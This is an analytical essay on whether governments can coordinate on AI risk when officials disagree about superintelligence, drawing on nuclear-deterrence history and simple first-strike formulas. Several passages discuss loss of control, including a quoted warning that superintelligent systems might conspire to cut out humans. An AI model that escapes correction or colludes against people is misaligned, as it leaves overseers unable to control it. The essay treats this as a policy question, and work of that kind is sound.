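# Can decision-makers coordinate on AI risk when they disagree about superintelligence?

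## The question and the argument behind it

Governments are making policy on artificial intelligence (AI) while their officials and advisers disagree about what it will become. Some expect that within years machines will far exceed human ability, and could give one state dominance over the others or escape human control. Others expect an important technology of a familiar kind, closer to electricity than to the atomic bomb. People who disagree this much may be unable to deter one another, keep to a strategy or reach an agreement.

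Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, expressed that worry by asking whether the Cold War doctrine of Mutually Assured Destruction would have worked if decision makers "within countries" had held "vastly different conceptions" of how destructive nuclear weapons are. The question comes from "The Most Dangerous Fiction", an essay that circulated in 2025 and became a chapter of *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2026), edited by Rangeley and Fairfax. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the question at the end of a survey that sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects whoever builds superintelligence first to rule, another expects humanity to lose control of it, and the third expects AI to replace much human work but leave the world recognisable.

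Ó hÉigeartaigh's answer to his own question is plainly no. He wrote that the lack of a shared understanding of the stakes is likely to destabilise relations and undermine national strategies, international agreements and even deterrence. He thought this would hold whether or not the believers in near-term superintelligence are correct. The essay also claims that the US-China AI race began as a fiction, but neither claim depends on the other.

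### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable human. Some writers, including Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, instead compare it with the most competent humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

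A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all rivals militarily and economically. In the usual account, a state gains one in two stages. First, AI systems take over AI research, so progress compounds and a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The state then uses that lead to build weapons and defences, such as a missile shield that could make a rival's nuclear arsenal useless. Both stages are disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

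Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues its own ends. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, which puts some group of humans in power, it leaves no human group in power.

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from acting by convincing it that the response will harm it more than the act can benefit it. Mutually Assured Destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. MAD requires two arsenals, so it could not arise during the American monopoly on the bomb, which lasted about four years according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

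The logic fits on one line, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to AGI, includes that line for comparison. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the attacker's gain if it does, D the destruction the attacker suffers if it does not, and I a cost the attacker pays either way. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0,

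so a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Submarines that an enemy cannot find reduce π towards zero, which raises the threshold V* so high that it cannot be reached. Waiting is then safe for both sides.

In an invented example where I = 1 and π = 0.1, a leader who puts D at 100 will strike only for a prize above 910. A leader who thinks nuclear weapons are a tenth as destructive, and so puts D at 10, will strike for anything above 100, even though the arsenals are the same. Deterrence therefore depends on what the leader believes these quantities to be, which is why Ó hÉigeartaigh's question matters.

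### Three things "coordinate" can mean

Two hostile governments can deter each other without goodwill or a treaty, provided each can retaliate and believes the other would. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) modelled on mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

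A coherent national strategy requires coordination within one government, so that the officials who license chip exports, fund research, plan for war and negotiate abroad all work towards the same goal. The best goal depends heavily on what they expect of AI. If AGI is near and the first to reach it will dominate, denying a rival advanced chips makes sense. If AGI is far off, a government may do better to sell its chips and software as widely as it can, so that the world comes to depend on them. Officials who disagree about which is true will tend to undo each other's work.

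An agreement between governments goes further than deterrence because the parties accept limits on themselves. It usually needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping its word. Verification is expensive and intrusive, so governments will tolerate it only if they want the agreement quite badly.

Two states may deter each other for decades without a treaty, and a government whose ministries quarrel may still sign one. The original question places the disagreement within countries, whereas MAD operates between them, and the formula above treats each side as a single decision-maker. The argument therefore needs to explain how quarrels among officials in one capital could make deterrence between two capitals fail. At least two explanations seem plausible, though neither follows from the disagreement alone. A divided government may send signals that its rival cannot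 read, or its policy may swing when one faction replaces another, so that a threat or promise made this year means little the next.

### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Decision-makers hold very different beliefs about superintelligence: whether it is coming soon, and what it would do if it came.
2. Nuclear deterrence worked because leaders shared an understanding of the weapon.
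3. Deterrence, national strategy and international agreements on AI need a similar shared understanding.
4. So the divergence is likely to undermine all three, whoever is right about the technology.

The claim that beliefs diverge is the easiest to document. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) reports that key members of the Biden administration came to worry that AGI was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Officials under Trump disagree among themselves about this, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." The article's writer has co-authored work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's wider argument, though Krishnan's words are on the record.

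Talk of a race is weaker evidence of what people believe. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Secretary of Defense Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Neither remark requires a belief in superintelligence, since someone could say the same about drones. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that some people will push their country to win a race to AGI because they want a permanent advantage. Others, who think that is fantasy, will back many of the same measures to stay ahead in a "normal" technology, so the disagreement can stay hidden as long as both groups want the same budget.

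The claim about nuclear history combines two claims, that deterrence worked and that it worked because of shared understanding. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, takes the common view of the first, crediting MAD with preventing nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union for four decades. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, think societies have grown complacent because no nuclear war has happened so far, and they consider it nearly certain that deterrence will eventually fail. The four decades without nuclear war are also a single case, so luck could explain them too.

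The formula suggests that deterrence doesn't strictly require leaders to share the same beliefs. Suppose one leader puts D at 100 and another at 1,000. With the other numbers unchanged, their thresholds are 910 and 9,010, so neither will attack for a prize worth 50. Deterrence fails when someone's estimate of the damage is too low or their estimate of π is too high, but disagreement does no harm if everyone is sufficiently frightened. So the premise looks too strong if it means that leaders must hold the same view of the weapon, and much safer if it means only that each must understand that using it would be ruinous.

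Applying the lesson to AI is an argument by analogy, but it has some independent support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, concluded that MAIM can work only if the main parties "share some important foundational beliefs". Above all, each must believe that pressing ahead would bring a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. They add that this belief may rest mostly on thinking that the adversary sees frontier AI beyond a certain point as extremely dangerous or as a source of decisive advantage. Because that is a second-order belief, a belief about what someone else believes, the parties need to agree on considerably less about AI itself. An official who considers superintelligence a fantasy can still be deterred by a rival who takes it seriously, so long as the official knows that the rival does.

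The support is weaker for treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states accepted International Atomic Energy Agency inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Governments may believe less strongly in AI risk, in which case they would resist equally intrusive inspections. The paper assumes this motive for the nuclear signatories but does not demonstrate it. Even if the assumption is correct, it concerns how strongly each party believes in the danger, not whether the parties agree.

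Leaders could look at Hiroshima to see what an atomic bomb does, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and this difference supports the argument. Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay, expect policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that, until sufficiently capable systems exist, there can be no decisive evidence about whether people could keep advanced AI under control.

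The boldest part of the argument is the phrase "whoever is right" in its conclusion. If the believers are right, sceptics will see no need for emergency measures, and Amadori and colleagues fear that by the time events change the sceptics' minds, relations between the powers may be beyond repair or uncontrollable systems may already exist. If the sceptics are right and superintelligence is nowhere near, a government that believes otherwise can still do terrible damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly concludes its opponent is training the most advanced system yet in a data centre, considers firing missiles at the building, and so risks nuclear war.

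Both cases are coherent, but they show only that divergence can make coordination fail, while the conclusion is that it is likely to. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "need" means in the third step. If coordination requires a shared understanding, the conclusion follows. If a shared understanding only helps, divergence makes coordination harder by an unspecified amount, and each form of coordination has to be examined separately.

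### Two replies

One reply is that parties can cooperate for different reasons. Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning, then urge governments to set up international mechanisms before any consensus on superintelligence exists. They point out that sceptics have other dangers to worry about, such as mass unemployment and surveillance. Self-interest might also lead parties to cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state that weighs the potential harm from a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human ones against the benefit it expects from the race. A moratorium can become the selfish choice once the harm is great enough, and two governments could both reach that point with quite different estimates. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own remark about people backing the same race from opposite beliefs gives this reply some support, since it describes joint action without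 shared understanding, though he deplores the race.

The other reply is that shared belief can cause a race. If every government became convinced that the first to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, each would have a strong reason to build it first, or to attack a rival that seemed about to. Rendall and colleagues accept that disbelief may lead states to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes control, but they observe that it may also make preventive war less likely. Whether shared belief helps depends largely on which belief spreads. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumptions that might move the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, so leaders who thought them through would have reason to hold back. Leaders who all accepted the promise of dominance but ignored the risk of losing control would race harder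 because they agreed.

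## What people disagree about when they disagree about superintelligence

Someone who "believes in superintelligence" may mean any of five things: that people could build it, that they will build it soon, that a developer with a small lead would pull further ahead, that the leader could then overpower every other state, or that nobody would be able to control the result. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. Two officials who both expect superintelligence by 2030 can still want opposite policies if one fears that China will build it first and the other fears that nobody will be able to control it.

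Disagreements about feasibility and timing are the easiest to tell apart. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks that large language models cannot reach AGI, but he still expects AGI in "years, if not decades". Amadori and colleagues record that Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, puts it "many decades away".

Whether a small lead grows depends mainly on what happens once AI systems do the AI research. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles every eight weeks and a rival trails by eight weeks. The leader is then twice as capable. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one week, the same lag leaves the leader 2⁸ = 256 times as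 capable. The rival is still only eight weeks behind, though, and it might catch up by stealing or copying the leader's work.

No one knows whether research would speed up that much, either. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, says there are reasons to expect automated AI research to transform the economy, but that some people doubt the effects would be so dramatic. METR ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten experienced forecasters to find out where experts disagree most, but the sample is too small to show how common each view is.

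Even an actor with an enormous lead in AI would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it also had weapons its rivals could not counter and kept control of the AI system that supplied them.

### Three doctrines and the people who straddle them

Amadori and colleagues condense positions on these questions into three doctrines, which they drew from the public statements of researchers, executives and policy writers. The doctrines compare roughly as follows.

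| | Dominance | Extinction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within years? | Good chance | Strong possibility | Usually doubtful, though some adherents expect very fast progress |
| Does automated research speed up progress? | Yes, and the leader's gap keeps widening | Usually yes | Not enough to overturn the existing order |
| Could one state overpower the rest? | Yes | Perhaps briefly, before the AI takes over | No |
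| Can people keep control? | Yes, its builders can | No | Adherents expect no catastrophe |

Adherents of the dominance and extinction doctrines hardly differ on timing. They also agree that a superintelligence with goals of its own could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to restrain it. They disagree about whether engineers will learn in time to make such a system pursue its operators' goals (the alignment problem), and that disagreement alone can put two people in different camps.

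People who hold the replacement doctrine have less in common. Some expect AI to take over parts of jobs, and others expect hardly any paid human work to remain. But they all expect that separate states will survive, that people will still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers, and that AI will not wipe out humanity.

The researchers judge that three people fit the scheme fairly cleanly. Aschenbrenner represents dominance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who puts the chance of human extinction above 95%, represents extinction. LeCun, who puts that chance at zero, represents replacement. The researchers concede that many others do not fit. Many who mainly expect dominance also see a significant chance of catastrophe, while some who expect extinction think a contest for dominance makes it more likely.

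Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appears under all three headings. Amadori and colleagues cite his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as evidence for two of them. The essay fits dominance because Amodei imagines democracies turning their superiority in AI into "a durable advantage", and replacement because the economy and the system of states survive. He has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, a figure that includes deliberate misuse and wars that AI might provoke. He can consistently expect fast progress, think a lead might last, and consider disaster unlikely but far from negligible, so a scheme that puts each person in one category would leave out some of his views.

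Even Aschenbrenner, supposedly a clear case of someone who fears a rival getting superintelligence first, warns that without a solution to alignment, superintelligent systems might "simply conspire to cut out the humans". Dan Hendrycks, who led the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, also fears both a rival's dominance and a loss of control to AI. He and his co-authors compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and in 2023 he put the chance of extinction from AI at 80%. Yet Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race and then offer China a deal, whereas Hendrycks wants states to threaten sabotage to deter any bid for dominance. Knowing that someone fears both outcomes therefore tells us little about which policy they will support, because that depends on which danger they think is greater and how they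 expect a rival to behave.

The opposite combination, fast progress without upheaval among states, is harder to document. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that AGI will probably arrive during the current presidential term. Amadori and colleagues classify him under replacement because his essay on the economics of AI (2021) describes a future in which the price of labour falls towards zero while taxes, property and governments carry on. But an essay about tax policy may leave geopolitics out, so it is weak evidence that Altman expects states to continue undisturbed.

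### Would a nuclear deterrent survive superintelligence?

The political scientist James Fearon argues for that combination in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He thinks AGI, a term he stretches to cover superintelligence, will not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His argument does not depend critically on when the technology arrives, and he says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might threaten people on their own. None of the three doctrines describes him well, because he takes a firm position on decisive advantage but none on control.

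Fearon begins with the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army, so who could invade whom no longer depended on size. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. A rival that AI had made vastly richer and better armed would face the same obstacle to invading a nuclear-armed state. Fearon compares the old contests between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger party tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome.

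A state could escape this condition only with a first strike that disarms its enemy or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender can also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and hide weapons in new places. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that the powers could station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no anti-submarine force could follow.

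Defence looks harder still. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling small bombs into its enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or sending them into ports on underwater drones. Fearon thinks that only something close to universal mind control could guarantee a defence against all of these attacks.

Aschenbrenner holds nearly the opposite. He expects the advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, as Amadori and colleagues quote him. A great deal depends on who is right. In the earlier invented example, the break-even prize for a first strike was 910 when π, the chance of disarming the enemy, stood at 0.1. At π = 0.9 it falls to

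(1 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.9 ≈ 12.

Fearon's claim is partly that π will stay low and partly that no leader could be confident it had risen.

Fearon seems to be right on the narrow point about missile defence, since interceptors can't stop a bomb in a shipping container. His case is weaker on speed. Countermeasures take time, and if progress is as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a state's old forces might become vulnerable before it has hidden new ones. Fearon would presumably respond that the attacker also needs time to build factories, sensors and weapons. He also reasons from limits identifiable today, such as the laws of physics, the unpredictability of random choices and missing information. He compares argument without such limits to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. That complaint is fair, but it does not prove that a superintelligence would be bound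 by the limits he has thought of.

His conclusion also applies only to states that have nuclear weapons. Fearon grants that AI could help an army defeat a non-nuclear opponent or seize marginal territory, and he worries more about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens than about a war between great powers. Even if he is right, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology. If they fear that a rival is about to acquire a disarming strike, they may attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

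### How far apart the forecasts are

Most of the survey evidence is about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) alongside a group of superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked both groups how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they expected this if it happened.

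The definition was demanding. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, a commercially available system would have to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that surpassed lawyers, programmers and scientists but fell short in one desk job would not count. (A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

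The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Under the same condition, they also gave a 25% chance that it would arrive in 2039 or earlier, or about 20% overall.

People at the leading AI companies expect a much shorter wait, though often for a different milestone. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the Google DeepMind founder expects AGI in two to three years, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His forecast is about two decades earlier than the panel's 2050, but the two are compatible, because a system with human-level cognition might still fall short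 of the best professionals in some desk jobs, or cost too much to run.

A survey that puts the same question to different people avoids this problem. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly identical questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. On average, staff said AI could cover 75% of their own working time by then, while employed adults said 28%. The two groups rated today's AI similarly, so most of the gap concerns the future. Staff may expect more because they see the technology up close, or because they chose to work at Anthropic and have a stake in its success, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

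Recent results favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts less so, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the institute's spring survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Such short-run misses are a reason to lean towards an earlier date than the panel's 2050, though they don't prove that 2050 is wrong for a much harder milestone.

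People who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can still disagree widely about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Everyone received the same descriptions of these scenarios, so the researchers could separate beliefs about the pace of AI from beliefs about its effects. Beliefs about effects accounted for most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy. When told to suppose that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists forecast annual growth of only about 3.5%.

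Anthropic's survey seems to suggest the opposite. In both of its groups, the public and Anthropic staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in each group, so the groups seemed to differ over what AI will be able to do and hardly at all over what follows. When Anthropic fed the answers into its own economic model, the median growth for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, according to PyTorchKR. But because the same model converted everyone's answers into growth, those figures couldn't show any disagreement about how the economy responds to AI. Karger and colleagues' study is better designed to detect that disagreement. Neither study covered military dominance or loss of control. If the pattern in Karger and colleagues' study holds for those risks, officials could agree on when superintelligence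 will arrive and still disagree about whether to fear it.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

If one official puts the chance of superintelligence by 2035 at 90% and another puts it at 10%, they disagree. If both put it at 50%, they agree, although neither knows what will happen. The average is 50% in both cases, so a government can't tell from the average whether its officials disagree or share the same uncertainty. The extinction estimates that Amadori and colleagues list include examples of both. Yudkowsky and LeCun disagree about as much as two people can, while the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano both put the chance at 50%.

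Survey figures also mix individual uncertainty with disagreement between people. The panel's conditional forecast for AGI has a 25% point at 2039 and a 75% point at 2065, and that 26-year gap mostly reflects a typical expert's uncertainty rather than disagreement between experts. The 39% in Anthropic's survey is a share of people and doesn't measure how confident any of them were. In the same spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an impact on the scale of electricity and another 35% to something bigger, comparable to agriculture or even the rise of humans. Those averages could come from experts who were each unsure or from confident experts who disagreed with one another. There was at least some disagreement, since 53% of the experts who had also answered in 2025 named the electricity level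 as the most likely outcome and the rest named another.

Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about disagreement among officials. Officials who are all unsure might still agree on precautions, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, but they have less reason to agree if they are certain of opposite things.

However, a person's profession is a poor guide to their view. Karger and colleagues found that differences between their groups were small compared with the differences within them. A minister who hears different forecasts from an economist and an AI company employee may attribute the gap to their jobs, but a second economist could have disagreed with the first by just as much.

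## Whether nuclear deterrence depended on a shared understanding of the bomb

Cold War leaders disagreed about nuclear weapons more than Ó hÉigeartaigh's question suggests. One Soviet premier warned that nuclear war would end civilisation, and his colleagues condemned him for saying so. Mao Zedong said that nuclear war might kill half of humanity but socialism would still win. American war planners left fire damage out of their estimates for decades. No nuclear war followed, but this may be because deterrence needs less agreement than the argument implies, or because the superpowers may have been lucky.

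### The beliefs that deterrence requires

In a San Francisco speech, *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), the American defence secretary Robert McNamara defined "assured destruction" as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor even after a surprise first strike. To be deterred, he said, a potential aggressor must believe that this ability exists and that the United States would certainly use it. For destruction to be mutually assured, each side must believe that enough of the enemy's weapons would survive its first strike, that the enemy would fire them, and that the damage would outweigh any gain from attacking.

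Planners could disagree widely about how destructive each weapon was and still expect a retaliatory strike to do enormous damage. McNamara estimated that 400 American weapons, averaging over a megaton each, would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The United States kept more than 2,200 on alert. A Soviet planner who thought each weapon was only a fifth as destructive as McNamara did would still have expected roughly the same damage if the whole alert force got through.

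Doubt about whether the enemy would retaliate is more dangerous. The break-even formula for a first strike, V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π, takes it for granted that an enemy who still has weapons will use them. Suppose instead that the attacker puts the chance of this at r, and that the attacker wins the prize V if the enemy holds its fire. The chance of suffering retaliation is then q = (1 − π)r, and the formula becomes

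V* = (I + qD) / (1 − q).

With the same invented numbers as before (I = 1, π = 0.1, D = 100) and certain retaliation, a leader attacks only if the prize exceeds 910, as in the original formula. A leader who thinks the damage would be half as bad (D = 50) attacks for any prize above 460. But a leader who keeps D at 100 and thinks the enemy has only an even chance of retaliating attacks for any prize above 84. Both leaders are wrong by a factor of two, but the one who misjudges the enemy's resolve is far more likely to start a war than the one who misjudges the damage.

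American strategists worried a good deal about resolve. In 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote a memo that reached President Kennedy. According to Gavin in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, Schelling thought an early threat of all-out nuclear war over the city was neither wise nor credible, and suggested planning for limited nuclear strikes, mainly to show resolve rather than to destroy the targets. Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken such a strike for the start of a general war and responded accordingly. Two governments could misread each other in this way even if they agreed completely about what the bomb does.

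### What Soviet and Chinese leaders said

On March 12, 1954, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a third world war "would mean the destruction of world civilization." Time's *Facing the Facts* reported that this was news to Soviet citizens, whose leaders had told them for years that a new war would destroy only the capitalist system. But Malenkov soon told one chamber of the Soviet parliament that any aggressor would be crushed, and the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the other that a war would bring down capitalism, according to a later report in Time.

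His colleagues attacked him for the original remark anyway. In the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), a partial transcript of the meeting that moved to dismiss Malenkov, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov calls the remark "a very dangerous theoretical error." Molotov reasoned that communists, who exist to overthrow capitalism, could hardly admit that the war that ended capitalism would also end everything else. He complained that even Palmiro Togliatti, the Italian communist leader, had begun to repeat the line. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) records that eight days later Khrushchev told party members in the parliament that such talk would "demobilize people" and help the enemy.

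Both men objected to what the remark would do to morale, and neither estimated the damage a nuclear war would do. In its decree against Malenkov, the party complained that the remark suited imperialists who were "counting on intimidating people with atomic blackmail." That was a sensible worry for the weaker side, since a government that admits how much it fears a war invites threats of one. But Malenkov was also losing a power struggle, and most of the decree concerns other things, such as his closeness to the disgraced secret-police chief Lavrenti Beria and his record on farming. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Khrushchev privately thought a nuclear war survivable, and better evidence that Soviet leaders had reasons to understate the danger in public, whatever they believed.

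Mao went further than Khrushchev. In *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, Mao (1957) told a Moscow conference of communist parties that a future war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and probably more. He said that if half of humanity died, imperialism would be gone and the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years. Mao had made this argument to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who was more pessimistic.

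In the same speech, though, Mao called the prospect "very scary" and said that his aim was fifteen years of peace. He spoke quite differently three months later when, according to the Wilson Center's *Conversation of Mao Zedong with Soviet Ambassador Pavel Yudin (Excerpt)* (1958), he called it inconceivable that anything could come of fighting an atomic war. He said four hydrogen bombs would probably be enough to destroy West Germany, and he expected the capitalist and socialist countries to end up banning such weapons as they had banned chemical ones. China had no bomb at the time, so neither statement shows how Mao would have behaved as a party to a nuclear stand-off.

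Still, Mao did not underestimate the bomb if he expected 900 million deaths and suspected that the figure was too low. He disagreed with Malenkov, and apparently with Nehru, about whether anything worth having would be left. In the formula, D is how bad a leader judges the damage to be, which depends on the leader's values as well as on physics, so even a perfectly accurate briefing on blast and fallout would not have settled their disagreement.

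### War plans and damage estimates

It was harder to know what the Soviet armed forces believed. In a 1977 essay in Commentary magazine, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", the Harvard historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet doctrine had never accepted the American idea that nuclear war would be suicide for both sides. Pipes had recently led Team B, a group of hawkish outsiders whom CIA director George H. W. Bush had assigned to compete with the agency's own analysts. According to a Virginia Military Institute history, Team B concluded that the CIA had misjudged Soviet capabilities and interpreted offensive plans as defensive.

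Later interviews with former Soviet officials suggest that Pipes understood the war plans better than the beliefs of the leaders who approved them. The contractor BDM collected the interviews for the Pentagon as the Soviet Union was falling apart. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, they show that Soviet leaders recognised nuclear war would be a catastrophe but still supported preparing to fight one. One general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when officers asked him to push a button during an exercise, and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it really was an exercise. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, used testimony of this kind to check what American analysts had believed at the time. Former officials have some reason to present themselves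 as prudent in hindsight, which makes the interviews weaker evidence, but Brezhnev's reported fear is hard to reconcile with confidence in victory.

Armies plan to win because their job is to prepare for deterrence failing, and American planners were doing much the same. Deterrence held whether or not Pipes was right. If he was right, the two sides held different theories of nuclear war. If he was wrong, influential people in Washington misjudged what Soviet leaders believed, which presumably helped to drive American arms spending.

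Lynn Eden, a scholar at Stanford, found in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that even the American specialists who calculated bomb damage based their predictions on blast and ignored fire, although fire had devastated Hiroshima. Blast seemed easier to predict, and the planners' organisations had built their methods around it. With large weapons, however, fire can destroy a much wider area than blast does. Planners who leave it out will tend to ask for more warheads than they need, so the error mattered for the size of the arsenal. It probably mattered little for deterrence, because the damage they did count was already intolerable.

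Another dispute began in 1983, when Carl Sagan and other American scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill much of the planet, an effect they called nuclear winter. Three years later, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the cooling would be milder. Jervis cited them in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) when he wrote that a nuclear war would not exterminate humanity, though its worldwide effects would be ten times worse than those of any earlier war.

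In the formula, a nuclear winter would raise I, the harm an attacker suffers whether or not the enemy retaliates. Even an attacker certain of disarming the enemy (π = 1) would need a prize greater than I, and if that harm included famine at home, a perfectly successful attack could be suicidal. That would have given leaders a new reason for restraint. But the superpowers had been deterring each other for about two decades before anyone published the nuclear winter calculation, so deterrence can't have depended on their agreeing about it.

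### What the two sides did accept

Both sides had some evidence that nobody could dismiss. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes the impact of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs as "instantaneous and visible to all." Governments could also show one another their tests. The Institute of Chinese Studies (2021) published an account of Mao and his general Peng Dehuai in a Kremlin screening room, watching a film of the first Soviet atomic explosion. Beforehand, Peng says of the bomb, "I also want to see how big a deal it really is!" The dialogue reads like a reconstruction, but such a film could do more to align two governments' beliefs than any argument about theory.

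According to a State Department history of the Johnson administration, leaders in Washington and Moscow both understood by the mid-1960s that a general war between them could quickly become a destructive nuclear one. The records of their talks on missile defence show that they agreed much less about what to do about it.

McNamara thought that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems were dangerous because they weakened the threat of retaliation. If one side could shoot down most of the missiles the other had left after a first strike, the other would have to build more to restore the threat, and both would end up poorer and no safer. In London in February 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, called the American position "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what sort of philosophy concerned itself with killing people as cheaply as possible. Yet the State Department's *British Discussions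 with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) also records him saying that he fully understood how defences on one side stimulate new offensive weapons on the other. He still rejected McNamara's conclusion because he thought that if every country perfected its defences, nuclear war would lose its force.

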